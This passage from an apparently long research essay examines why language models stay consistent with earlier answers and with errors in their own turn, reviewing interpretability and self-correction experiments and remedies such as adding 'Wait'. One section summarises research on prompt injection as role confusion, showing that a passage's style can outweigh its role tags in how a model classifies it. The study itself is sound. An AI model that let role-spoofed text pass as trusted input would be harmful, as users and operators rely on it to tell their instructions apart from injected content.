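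Log-odds can make a small change look large. A coupling of 2.3 could mean a rise from 50% to 91%, or from 99% to 99.9%. In about two thirds of the pairs, the post-trained models gave at least 99% probability to one answer to the second question when it was asked alone. The probability of Yes on the second question shifted by 0.06 to 0.22 on average in 21 of the models. In Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest, it shifted by 0.71 and the coupling was positive for every pair, so that model comes close to repeating its last answer.

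### The commitment direction

Armstrong also looked at what the first answer leaves behind in the network. For each question q, he recorded the residual stream at the answer token, once after an inserted Yes and once after an inserted No. He called the difference between the two the commitment direction:

d_q(l) = h_l(Yes; q) − h_l(No; q)

Here h_l is the internal state at layer l. The direction depends only on q, because the model has not yet read the second question. Two questions have similar directions if their differences point the same way.

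The similarity of two questions' directions predicted their coupling on entities that Armstrong had not used to choose the layer. Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across the 22 models and tended to be higher in larger ones. Part of this correlation could arise because the questions resemble each other, but ρ was still between 0.27 and 0.68 after he controlled for the similarity of their wording and of the model's states before the answer.

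The author account predicts something like this. A predictor trained on many people's opinions should have learned how often people who call chess a sport also call it physically demanding. The persona account predicts the same for a character, so the result does not distinguish between the two accounts. Simple copying does not predict the result, because a copied Yes would push every second answer toward Yes. Exposure bias does not predict it either, because Yes and No are both familiar answers.

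Armstrong then averaged the commitment directions over all the questions to get one shared direction for each model. Across a band of middle layers, he replaced each state's component along that direction with the component's average value on ordinary text. This left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, including when he grouped the pairs by the model's confidence in its second answer. In the post-trained models, doing the same to a random direction left at least 75%.

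The author account doesn't easily explain why a single direction works for every topic. Someone who thinks chess is a sport and someone who thinks lawyers are honest have little in common, yet nearly all of the effect passes through the same direction in both cases. The direction looks more like a record that the last answer was Yes than like a belief about chess. A supporter of the account could reply that the model infers only a weak trait, such as a tendency to answer Yes to any survey question.

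Armstrong thinks that an answer leaves much the same trace whatever the question, and that this trace affects later questions differently. To test this, he added a fixed-size step toward Yes along the shared direction in conversations that contained a No. The step's effect on a second question usually predicted the sign and size of the coupling, while the strength of the first question's trace along the direction did not.

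The shared direction also carries a general leaning toward yes or no. Removing it everywhere made Gemma-2-27B far worse at predicting ordinary text, so Armstrong left the first token of each conversation untouched. That avoided most of the damage, but some models still changed their answers to single questions with no earlier answer. Qwen3-1.7B kept only 60% of its original answers and Qwen3-4B 66%, although 16 of the 19 post-trained models kept at least 90%. In the models that changed most, removing the direction may have disturbed how they answer any yes/no question, as well as the influence of the earlier answer.

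In small models, a few attention heads carry the effect of the earlier answer to the later one. When Armstrong copied the outputs of the ten most influential heads from the Yes conversation into the No conversation, he reproduced all of the coupling in the three base models and the three smallest post-trained ones, but only 28% to 40% of it in the models with 70 billion parameters or more. The evidence for induction heads is similarly clean in small models and less direct in large ones. It would be useful to know how many of Armstrong's ten heads are induction heads.

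### Before and after post-training

Armstrong had a base model and a post-trained version of it in three cases, one of which also included a second post-trained version. In the table, a question "responds in reverse" if the added step toward Yes moved the answer toward No.

| Model | Pairs with positive coupling | Questions that respond in reverse | Average shift in the probability of Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
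| Mistral-7B, base | 93% | 0% | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B, post-trained | 48% | 49% | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 74% | 0% | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B, post-trained | 52% | 14% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, post-trained | 12% | 96% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 63% | 21% | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, post-trained | 44% | 43% | 0.09 |

The base models seem to copy more than the post-trained ones. After post-training, the first answer shifts the second in the same direction in only about half of the pairs, and in far fewer for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The size of the shift shrank in Mistral-7B, stayed the same in Qwen2.5-7B and more than doubled in Qwen3-4B. If exposure bias caused the effect and post-training gave these models practice in continuing their own replies, we would expect the effect to shrink in all three.

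A consistent respondent should produce some negative couplings, so the fall in positive coupling does not by itself show a loss of consistency. For example, a person who says that chess is a sport may be less willing to call it mainly a hobby. Each of the four groups has six questions, which make 15 pairs, or 60 in all. "Fruit", "vegetable" and "nut" mostly exclude one another, so those three pairs should be negative. People are probably less likely to see social groups they call overpaid as honest, trustworthy, public-spirited, competent or respected, which gives five more negative pairs. Those five good qualities should go together, giving ten positive pairs. If the other 42 pairs could be positive or negative, this rough count implies that a consistent respondent would have positive coupling in between 17% and 87% of pairs.

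Base Mistral-7B and Qwen3-0.6B lie above that range, and both seem to favour a second Yes after a first one even where the two answers conflict. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 lies below it, so it must sometimes answer against its earlier opinion where the two should agree. The other models in the table fall inside the range, so they may be consistent, but this doesn't establish it. A better test would be to ask people which answers go together and compare the sign of each coupling with their judgments.

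### Changing the system prompt

Armstrong repeated the experiment on six models with a system prompt that described a helpful assistant instead of an adult taking a survey. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the share of pairs with positive coupling rose from 12% to 81%, and the ten attention heads that had carried the coupling under the survey prompt now counteracted it. The share also rose in Qwen2.5-7B, from 44% to 62%, and in Llama-3.1-8B, from 19% to 33%. It changed by no more than about three points in the two Gemma models and Mistral-7B.

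The persona account fits this result best, because the prompt changes the speaker but not the questions. However, it did not predict which way the coupling would move. There is no reason to expect an ordinary adult's second answer to usually go against the first, and the people in the Gallup poll did the opposite. The post-trained Qwen3-4B, which comes from the same base model, had positive coupling in 52% of pairs under the survey prompt. The reversal therefore seems to depend at least as much on the details of post-training as on the character the prompt describes.

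Kang tested the same model and found that its answers were nearly certain for 17 of 18 pairs of questions when he asked for its own judgment, and for 7 of 8 when he asked it to play a survey respondent. A count of positive couplings gives every pair the same weight, even if the answer hardly moves, so part of the difference between 12% and 81% may come from answers that were already nearly certain. Changing which label stood for which answer also altered several of Kang's results, though Armstrong did average over two versions of each prompt that listed Yes and No in opposite orders.

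### Limits of the experiment

Armstrong inserted every first answer. When a model is nearly certain, one of the two inserted answers is a word it would almost never have chosen. G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models track how surprising each token is, so these models may process an improbable answer differently from one they generated. If they give it less weight or react against it, the insertion could cause some of the reverse responses. Comparing probable with improbable first answers might show whether this happens.

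The comparison by training stage relies on three base models, which received the questions in a chat format they had no post-training to follow. The first answer was always in the model's own turn, so the experiment cannot show whether the same Yes would leave the same trace if it appeared in a user's message.

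## What each account predicts about role labels

Moving a false claim from the Assistant's turn to the user's message changes who appears to have made it, but not its wording. The three accounts make different predictions about this move, and the exposure-bias account makes two, depending on which stage of training is assumed to be the cause.

### Four predictions

On the author account, an error is evidence about whoever seems to have written it. If the user wrote it, the reply comes from someone else, and the model has no reason to expect the same mistake again. In the worked example of careful and mistaken authors, after a false claim, the same speaker's next claim is false 74.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% for an unrelated speaker's. But the model can infer who is speaking from vocabulary and phrasing as well as role labels, and a base model learns to do this before post-training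 introduces any labels. A user's message that reads like the Assistant's prose might therefore push the model toward consistency to some extent, as the Assistant's own words do.

In the strict form of the exposure-bias account, the problem is the false sentence itself, which human text rarely contains. The sentence is equally unfamiliar under any role label, so moving it to a different label should change nothing.

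In another form of the exposure-bias account, the label's effect comes from post-training. The example answers that teach a model to be an assistant contain almost no errors, while user messages contain plenty, and some example answers presumably correct those errors. The model would then get practice handling a user's mistakes but almost none handling mistakes in its own turn. If this account is right, the label should matter after post-training but not in a base model, and training on answers that contain errors should reduce the label's effect.

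On the persona account, the model is under pressure to stay consistent with the Assistant's turns because it is writing that character's lines. The strength of the pressure depends on the character. An honest expert would drop its own mistake as readily as it corrected a user's, a vain one would correct only the user, and a servile one might adopt the user's mistake. The account is compatible with all three, so it makes a firm prediction only if someone has first established the Assistant's character.

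| Account | Effect of moving the claim to the user's message | What else should matter |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Weaker pressure | Writing style and other clues to the speaker |
| Exposure bias, strict form | None | How rare the claim is in human text |
| Exposure bias, post-training form | Weaker pressure, but only after post-training | How often example answers contain errors |
| Persona | Weaker pressure, unless the Assistant defers to users | The Assistant's character |

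### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) made this comparison with 14 open models that answer without first writing private reasoning. The error was either internal, placed in the Assistant's turn for the model to continue, or external, placed in the user's message for the model to answer in a new turn. In one example, the question was what 1 + 1 is and the error was "The answer is 3." The model ended its turn without correcting the error when it was internal, but replied that the answer is 2 when it was external.

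Tsui used three sets of errors. One has 286 trivial mistakes, such as giving C as the letter after A. Another has 1,313 school mathematics problems where GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake into a correct solution. The last has 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models actually made. The table shows how often, on average, the 14 models still reached the right answer.

| Error set | External error | Internal error |
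|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% |
| Errors from real solutions | 62.0% | 20.0% |

Tsui summarises the gap as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − P(right answer | internal error) / P(right answer | external error)

The blind spot rate is 0 if the role label makes no difference and 1 if the model never recovers from internal errors but sometimes recovers from external ones. Tsui also sets it to 0 for a model that never recovers from external errors. The average was 64.5%. In four of the models, the rate averaged 62.8% on logic puzzles and problems about tracking shuffled objects. Two closed models from Anthropic also had a blind spot, with rates of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors when they were external and 42.7% when they were internal, so lack of knowledge cannot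 explain its failures on the internal ones.

These results are hard to reconcile with the strict exposure-bias account. The words are the same in both conditions, so the sentence's rarity cannot cause the gap.

Tsui's formula also gives a blind spot in the worked example. The next claim is true 25.5% of the time from the same speaker and 94.5% of the time from a stranger, so the blind spot is 73%. The example's numbers are invented, so the similarity to 64.5% is not evidence. If mistaken speakers make up only 0.1% of the starting mix, as they might after successful post-training, the blind spot falls to 7%. A model that strongly expected a careful Assistant should therefore recover from a single internal error nearly as often as from an external one. Most of these models did not, so either they lack that expectation or something other than an inference about the speaker causes much of the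 gap.

The models also differed greatly. On the trivial questions, Llama-4-Scout recovered from 97.6% of internal errors and Qwen3-14B from 0.4%. The author account gives no obvious reason to expect such a difference between models that learned from broadly similar web text. Under the persona account and the post-training form of the exposure-bias account, the difference can be explained by how developers trained the models afterwards.

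### What post-training adds

Tsui counted correction markers, words such as "Wait" and "However", in collections of examples that developers use for post-training. In five collections without reasoning traces, the median example had none, and at least 95% of examples had at most one. In two large collections that reasoning models had written, the medians were 30 and 170. The low counts in the first five support the claim that example answers seldom show someone catching a mistake. They don't show that the answers often correct the user, because many such corrections would contain the same words. Still, some corrections contain none of the listed markers, such as "I'm afraid that's not correct", which the model told the user in Tsui's example about 1 + 1.

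A comparison across training stages supports the post-training form more directly. *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs* (Pan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on conversations in which the user and the Assistant had given conflicting information. Most models with ordinary post-training strongly favoured the user's version, while base models and reasoning models were close to neutral. In controlled fine-tuning experiments, training on human preferences increased the bias toward the user and training on reasoning reduced it.

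The author account does not easily explain why the base models are neutral. If a base model inferred two speakers from the labels, it should predict that the Assistant will repeat what the Assistant said earlier. But base models may not infer speakers from the labels, because they have not been post-trained on a chat format.

Tsui's models corrected the user's error but kept the Assistant's, whereas most of Pan and colleagues' models favored the user's claim over the Assistant's. One likely reason is that a model can check whether 1 + 1 is 3, but may have only the conversation to rely on when two speakers disagree about a fact it can't verify. It also matters that nobody challenges the Assistant's errors in Tsui's experiment. A model could keep an unchallenged claim but abandon it when a user contradicts it.

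Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found both tendencies in one experiment. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then showed it advice attributed to a fictitious second model and invited it to change its answer. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when "xx" replaced the first answer in the conversation and 13.1% of the time when the answer was visible. This measures consistency pressure almost directly, because it compares the same question with and without the earlier answer. Yet the models also gave opposing advice more weight than Bayes' rule implies.

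Qwen3 models can run with or without private reasoning, using the same parameters. Tsui found that Qwen3-14B recovered from internal errors 11.7% of the time on average without reasoning and 84.3% of the time with it. Changing the format can therefore greatly change the result even when the role label and the network stay the same. Supporters of the persona account could say that the format selects a more self-critical speaker, while supporters of the exposure-bias account could say that the model practised on different kinds of examples in each format. The reasoning mode also gives the model more room to check its work, which would help on either account.

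### A direction for conversational role

Tsui looked for an internal counterpart of the label in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At the last token of each error, Tsui recorded the residual stream twice, once for the internal error and once for the external one, and averaged the difference over N errors:

d = (1/N) Σᵢ [hᵢ(internal) − hᵢ(external)]

Tsui calls d the conversational-role direction. It separates the same words in two different turns, whereas Armstrong's commitment direction separates a Yes from a No in the same turn. From the middle layers onward, the directions Tsui computed from the three error sets were more similar than expected by chance, so d seems to depend little on the subject of the error.

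Tsui then tested whether changing this part of the internal state changes what the model writes. While the model processed an internal error, Tsui subtracted a multiple of d from the residual stream at the last error token, in layer 13 only. This moves the state toward the one the model would have if the user had made the error. The table shows the share of right answers after subtracting three times d and after subtracting three times a random vector of the same length as d. Tsui computed d from the school mathematics problems and used it for all three sets.

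| Model and error set | Internal error | Steered along d | Random direction | External error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, trivial questions | 13.6% | 48.6% | 0.0% | 79.7% |
| Llama, school mathematics | 1.9% | 25.8% | 1.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama, real errors | 2.0% | 13.4% | 2.2% | 18.1% |
| Qwen, trivial questions | 55.9% | 63.3% | 59.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen, school mathematics | 19.0% | 31.4% | 19.1% | 89.5% |
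| Qwen, real errors | 14.1% | 20.5% | 14.5% | 57.6% |

Steering along d beat the random direction by a statistically significant margin in every row except Qwen's trivial questions, where steering the opposite way did just as well. The effect was mostly much smaller than the effect of actually moving the error.

Subtracting exactly one d should be the easiest to interpret, because it makes the average internal state equal to the average external state at that token and layer. On school mathematics, this raised Llama's score only from 1.9% to 3.4% and Qwen's from 19.0% to 25.6%. Larger multiples worked better, but they push the state beyond any that external errors produce. The role information at that token and layer therefore seems to account for little of the gap. However, the role label is still in the prefix, where attention heads can read it again at every later token.

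When Tsui subtracted five times the direction d, Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens an Assistant turn before correcting the error, as though its own text were a user's message. This suggests that d carries information about whose turn it is.

*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) also reports a role direction, but one found without using errors. The researchers asked a model to interpret 720 real conversations, on 24 kinds of subject, from the user's perspective and from the Assistant's. The difference between the model's average internal states in the two cases gave a direction for the user role, and steering along it made the model better at imitating a user. This direction concerns the perspective from which the model interprets a conversation, so it may differ from Tsui's, which concerns the turn that a piece of text belongs to.

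### Label and turn position

Tsui's two conditions differ in more than the role label. An external error comes in the user's turn, before the model starts its reply, while an internal error comes partway through the reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot vary label and position independently, and limits the claims to conversational role rather than authorship.

The position of the answer could matter a great deal. Once the Assistant has written "The answer is 3.", it has answered the question, and the natural next step is to stop. Stopping is scored as a failure to correct, although the model has written nothing to defend the answer. But a user who puts a question and a proposed answer in one message seems to be asking whether the answer is right, and the Assistant has to write something.

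Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, come closer to separating the two, because their models always receive the same instruction to check their reasoning just before they reply. The researchers inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the Assistant's earlier reasoning. In some conditions, they also repeated the claim as a user's message, as a tool's output, or as a "memory" in a system message, where developers normally put instructions. They counted how often the model explicitly called the claim wrong. At least one of the added copies significantly raised this rate in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject. The largest increase, from 0% to 93.3%, was in Llama-3.3-70B on logic puzzles when the copy was a user's message.

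With the instruction alone, the two largest open models reached the right final answer on 70.0% and 76.7% of the mathematics problems, though they named the error on only 0% and 16.7%. No added copy significantly changed the rate of right answers. When asked to check, these models often recomputed the result without saying so, whoever seemed to have made the error. Much of the gap in Tsui's experiment may therefore arise because nothing prompts the model to recheck its own unfinished turn.

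Chen and colleagues also varied how they set the copy apart from the surrounding text. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-72B on 30 mathematics problems.

| Second copy of the wrong claim | Problems on which the model named the error |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| In the Assistant's reasoning again | 7 |
| In square brackets | 10 |
| After the word "NOTE" | 11 |
| Inside a plain tag with no role | 12 |
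| As a user's message | 13 |
| In a system message, inside a nonsense tag | 9 |
| In a system message, inside a "memory" tag | 21 |

In this model, any visible boundary around the claim roughly doubled the rate, and the user's label added almost nothing more. The system label with a nonsense tag did no better than plain brackets, so the word "memory" must account for much of the highest rate. With 30 problems, differences of two or three problems mean little. Because all text in a chat belongs to some turn, the copies "with no role" lack only a label of their own. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model needs a separate object that it can name and reject. A label is only one way to supply that object.

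### Errors the models made themselves

Tsui's main results come from inserted errors, and the effect was much smaller with a model's own errors. Tsui collected mistakes that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made and not corrected, then put them in the user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the problems. In one of the two sources, leaving out the hardest mathematics raised the range from 6.1–9.9% to 10.5–12.5%.

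A low figure is expected because a model's own mistakes tend to come from questions it cannot answer. Tsui treats it as a lower bound on the share of errors that the model could have corrected. Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer after 65.2% of the external errors inserted in school mathematics, but after only 9.9% of its own errors in the first source. Problem difficulty explains some of that difference. The label can matter only for errors that the model can recognise, which were a small minority of the errors these small models actually made. Zhang and colleagues found much higher rates of recognition in GPT-4, but on questions designed so that false claims were easy to check.

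Tsui's full test requires a model that will continue an answer someone else began, which few closed models now allow. All 16 models in the main comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so nobody has established how large the gap is in the strongest current systems.

### Style against tags

The author account also predicts that style can outweigh the label. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how models represent style and labels internally. They put each passage of ordinary web text inside the tags for five roles in turn (system, user, private reasoning, Assistant and tool). They then trained a linear classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which tags surrounded a token. The words were the same for every role, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags.

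The researchers applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. With the correct tags, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. With all tags removed, that probability was 83%. When the researchers put the whole conversation inside user tags, it was still 85%, and the probability that the reasoning was a user's text was 2%. In other models, they put user-sounding text inside tool tags. In three of these models, the classifier gave the text a 79% to 88% probability of being a user's, only somewhat lower than when it was inside user tags.

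A classifier that had learned only from tags thus responded mainly to style. Ye and colleagues infer that models encode "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" as the same internal feature, and that style produces the stronger signal when the two conflict. This result would be expected from a predictor that infers the speaker from all the available evidence, including the tag. The post-training form of the exposure-bias account does not predict it, because that account concerns which turns contain errors, not how their text sounds.

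In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify who had sent particular passages in conversations with misleading cues. The models used both the content of a message and the structure around it, but some relied more on content and others on structure, so style is not always the stronger cue.

None of this shows that consistency pressure depends on style. Ye and colleagues measured which role a passage seems to have, and nobody has yet measured whether the Assistant is more likely to stay consistent with a false claim in its own style than with the same claim in a user's style. Style can't explain Tsui's gap either, because the words are the same in both conditions. "The answer is 3" has hardly any style, so the label and the turn boundary may have more effect there than they would around a long passage of distinctive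 prose.

### Which predictions hold up

The strict exposure-bias account predicts neutrality both before and after post-training. This fits the base models that Pan and colleagues tested, which were neutral, but it fails for post-trained models, in which identical words have different effects in different turns. The effect also varies among the labels that Chen and colleagues tried. In Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, a copy of the wrong claim raised the rate of explicit correction by 60 points when it was presented as a user's message and by 3 points when it was presented as a tool's output.

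The post-training form has the best evidence on where the asymmetry comes from. It correctly predicts that the asymmetry is nearly absent in base models and that reasoning training reduces it. Tsui also narrowed the gap by fine-tuning on examples of error correction, and even by adding the word "Wait" after the error. But this form needs the author account, or something like it, to explain why a model with no practice at correcting errors continues from an error instead of writing nonsense.

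The author account's prediction about a change of speaker fits Tsui's result, though that result might come from the turn boundary. Its prediction about style fits the internal measurements, but these don't yet provide evidence about pressure. The persona account also predicts the direction of Tsui's gap, but its distinctive prediction remains untested because none of these experiments changed the Assistant's character while keeping the labels fixed. The persona account is compatible with the differences between models and between Qwen3's two modes, but it would be compatible with almost any difference.

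### Separating label, boundary and style

A better experiment would place the same recognisable error in four positions:

| Position of the error | Author account | Exposure bias, post-training form | Persona account | Turn boundary alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's turn, which the model continues | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Assistant's finished turn, then a neutral user message and a new reply | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak |
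| User's message, which the model continues as the user | Strong | Weak | Depends on the user's character | Strong |
| User's message, then the Assistant's reply | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |

The entries give the consistency pressure that each account predicts. The strict exposure-bias account predicts the same pressure in every row. Tsui's experiment compares the first and last rows, on which all the other accounts agree. The two middle rows distinguish those accounts because each changes either the label or the boundary, but not both. The third row is unusual, but post-trained models can continue a user's message, as the coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues showed.

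Each position also needs a version without the error, as in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. Otherwise, the comparison shows only that one label has a stronger effect than another. Researchers should record both whether the model names the error and whether its final answer is right, because Chen and colleagues found that one can change without the other.

To test the effect of style, the researchers could write each error twice, once in the model's own style and once as a person would write it. A classifier like the one Ye and colleagues trained could confirm that the model represents the two passages as coming from different roles. If the pressure toward consistency depends on authorship, the passage in the model's own style should exert more of it, even when it is labeled as the user's.

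The test should include base models, which have no chat format of their own. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) used handwritten role markers to compare user and Assistant text in base models, and the same method would work here. The test also needs to cover several model families, because a result from one could easily mislead. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) studied conflicting instructions by separately varying a message's position, its real role and a written label. The written label outweighed the real system role in all 24 settings of the Qwen models but in neither of the two gpt-oss models.

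Researchers could run only part of this experiment on closed models. The first and third rows require a model to continue an unfinished turn, which most closed models do not support. The second and fourth need only an ordinary conversation history, and Chen and colleagues inserted claims into the histories of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These two rows have the same turn boundary but different labels, so researchers could compare them on current models without special access.

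## What each account predicts about fixes

All three accounts predict that deleting a false claim from the prefix will work, because deletion removes the claim's influence on later text. Fixes that leave the claim in place are more informative, because the accounts make different predictions about which of them will work.

Deleting a mistake also requires some way to find it. *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studied this in models trained only on correct solutions to synthetic school mathematics problems. The models' most common mistake was to start computing a quantity before working out the quantities it depended on. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity predicted with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute. The classifier flagged about 60% of these mistakes just after the model had named the quantity.

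The researchers then had a program erase each flagged sentence and let the model write it again, with up to ten retries per solution. This raised accuracy more than beam search did, but it worked only if the model happened to write a better sentence on the next try. Like GPT-4 with its false factors, these models contained information that a step was wrong and continued from it anyway.

### Where the accounts disagree

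On the author account, a fix should work if it changes how often authors retract claims in the training text, or if it makes the current text look like the kind in which authors reconsider, as adding a word such as "Wait" does. Reasoning before the answer should also help, because the model then doesn't add a guess to the prefix before working through the problem. The step-by-step prompt in the snowballing study helped in this way. Better prediction of ordinary text should not help, since a perfect predictor would defend false claims as often as authors do in that text.

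If exposure bias is the cause, the model needs practice continuing its own text. Scheduled sampling (Bengio et al.) replaces some words of a training document with the model's own guesses but still trains the model to predict the document's next word. Suppose the document is "Is 9677 prime? Yes, it is" and the model guesses "No" instead of "Yes". The model is then trained to continue "Is 9677 prime? No" with ", it is", which exposes it to the error but doesn't teach it to correct it.

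In on-policy distillation, the model being trained writes the text, and a stronger model supplies the target probabilities for each next token. The effect depends on how the stronger model continues after a false claim. If it predicts human text very well, it may teach the weaker model to defend the claim. Reinforcement learning scores whole replies that the model wrote, so a reply that recovers from a false start can score as well as one that was right throughout.

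On the persona account, the fix is to change the character. Developers could train an Assistant that admits its mistakes or write prompts that change what a mistake implies about the speaker.

| Remedy | Author account | Exposure-bias account | Persona account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the claim | Works | Works | Works |
| Adding "Wait" after the claim | Works | Little effect | Works if it suggests a self-critical speaker |
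| Training on corrections of other writers' errors | Works | Works less well on the model's own errors | Works if the Assistant makes the corrections |
| Training on the model's own text to match human writing | No effect | Works | No effect |
| Rewarding right answers, however the model reaches them | Works | Works | Works |
| A prompt that excuses the error | Works if it changes the likely author | No effect | Works |
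| Documents that describe the Assistant as admitting mistakes | Little effect | No effect | Works |

The table has the same entry for rewards under all three accounts, but for different reasons. On the author account, for example, a reward works because it replaces the corpus's retraction rate as the target.

### Adding one word

Tsui placed a correction marker directly after each internal error and let the model continue. The table shows how often the 14 models then reached the right answer, on average.

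| Text after the error | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Errors from real solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Nothing, with the error in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

On average, "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without further training, so the models already had the ability to correct these errors.

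The author account predicts this result. Suppose authors retract 2% of their false claims, begin half of those retractions with "Wait", and write "Wait" after one in a thousand of the false claims they don't retract. After a false claim and "Wait", the probability of a retraction is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.00098), or 91%. But an ideal predictor would write "Wait" after only about 1.1% of false claims. This would explain why a model can readily correct an error when someone else supplies the "Wait" but seldom does so otherwise.

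The result is harder to explain by exposure bias, because the error is still in the prefix and the model has had no more practice with it. A supporter could say that a model relies on the nearest text when the prefix is unfamiliar, and that text is now "Wait", but this explanation again depends on what authors usually write after the word. The persona account can also explain the result, because a speaker who interrupts himself is probably self-critical. The result therefore does not distinguish the persona account from the author account.

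Tsui also tested whether "Wait" works by making the error look as if the user had written it. "Wait" moved the internal state along the conversational-role direction at layer 13 by only −0.09 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and −0.01 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where −1 is the average shift from an internal error to an external one. Tsui concludes that the word and the role direction work through nearly independent pathways. However, a full shift of −1 had closed little of the gap between internal and external errors, so the measurement shows only that "Wait" is independent of this one direction, not of the role label.

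These tests also used only wrong claims, and a word that leads a model to revise a wrong answer may also lead it to revise a right one. Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time and "Wait" repairs 80% of those errors, a gain of 4 points. If the word also spoils about 4.2% of the right answers, the gain disappears. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2025) reports that prompts or worked examples that made models better at correcting wrong answers could also make them worse at keeping right ones. *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* found that asking a model to correct itself could make it waver even on simple factual questions. Repeating the question and fine-tuning on a few samples both reduced the problem.

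### Learning from correction traces

A 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found no earlier study in which models successfully corrected themselves using feedback from a prompted model, except on tasks unusually suited to self-correction. Large-scale fine-tuning did work. One possible reason is that ordinary post-training data contains few corrections. In the five such collections where Tsui counted correction markers, even the example at the 99th percentile has only two, far fewer than a typical example written by a reasoning model.

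These are counts per example, and reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers, so the difference per word is smaller. The list of markers also includes "No" and "But", which have many other uses. A third collection of reasoning traces, s1K-1.1, falls between the two groups, with a median of zero and a 99th percentile of nine. Its creators also added "Wait" during generation to make their model keep reasoning, so the small number of markers may not have been enough to teach the habit.

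Tsui tested the explanation by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 short examples from the reasoning-model collection whose median example has 30 markers. Tsui used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. This reduced the blind spot by 76.0% on average.

| Error set | External error, before and after | Internal error, before and after | Blind spot, before and after |
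|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 79.7%, 67.8% | 13.6%, 61.9% | 82.9%, 8.8% |
| School mathematics | 65.2%, 55.6% | 1.9%, 36.3% | 97.1%, 34.7% |
| Errors from real solutions | 18.1%, 29.5% | 2.0%, 23.2% | 88.9%, 21.2% |

Some of the reduction in the blind spot comes from how it is calculated. On the first two sets, the fine-tuned model got worse at correcting the user's errors, which would narrow the gap even if it got no better at correcting its own. If its scores on the user's errors had stayed the same, the blind spot would have been 22% on trivial questions and 44% on school mathematics, so most of the improvement is real.

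More than 98% of the training examples came from outside mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematical errors, so it must have learned a general habit rather than facts about arithmetic. Tsui also ran a control with a version of the same data and concluded that the error-correction content was responsible for a large share of the reduction. The control does not isolate that content completely, because the remaining solutions still answered multiple-choice questions by eliminating wrong options, which is a kind of trial and correction.

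All three accounts predict that this training should work. A correction trace is a document whose author retracts a claim. It also gives the model practice in continuing from a mistake in the Assistant's turn. Finally, it portrays a speaker who catches his own mistakes, and that trait should carry over from other subjects to mathematics.

The experiment counts against the idea that a model can learn only from its own mistakes. Llama learned to recover from errors using mistakes in traces that other models had written. The errors in the test came from Tsui's rules, GPT-4.1 and other models' solutions, so the results don't show whether Llama also became better at catching its own.

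### Reasoning models

Models with much more of this training have little or no blind spot on real errors. Tsui tested two Llama models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 600,000 reasoning traces. The 8-billion-parameter model had a blind spot of 49.0% on trivial questions, 13.4% on school mathematics and 0.5% on real errors. The 70-billion-parameter model's figures were 11.3%, −3.1% and −5.0%. A negative blind spot means the model recovered from errors in its own turn slightly more often than from errors in the user's message.

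Reasoning models often produce the correction marker on their own. After an internal error in school mathematics, the first word from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen series, was "Wait" in 72.5% of cases. Adding the word to an ordinary model's output closes most of the gap. Averaged over the three error sets, Microsoft's phi-4 recovered from 32.5% of internal errors on its own and 70.1% with "Wait" added, while its reasoning version recovered from 70.7%. Qwen3-32B went from 4.5% without reasoning to 79.3% with "Wait", compared with 89.4% in its reasoning mode. On this test at least, much of the benefit of reasoning training is that it makes models more likely to start reconsidering. The test does not measure how often the models make mistakes.

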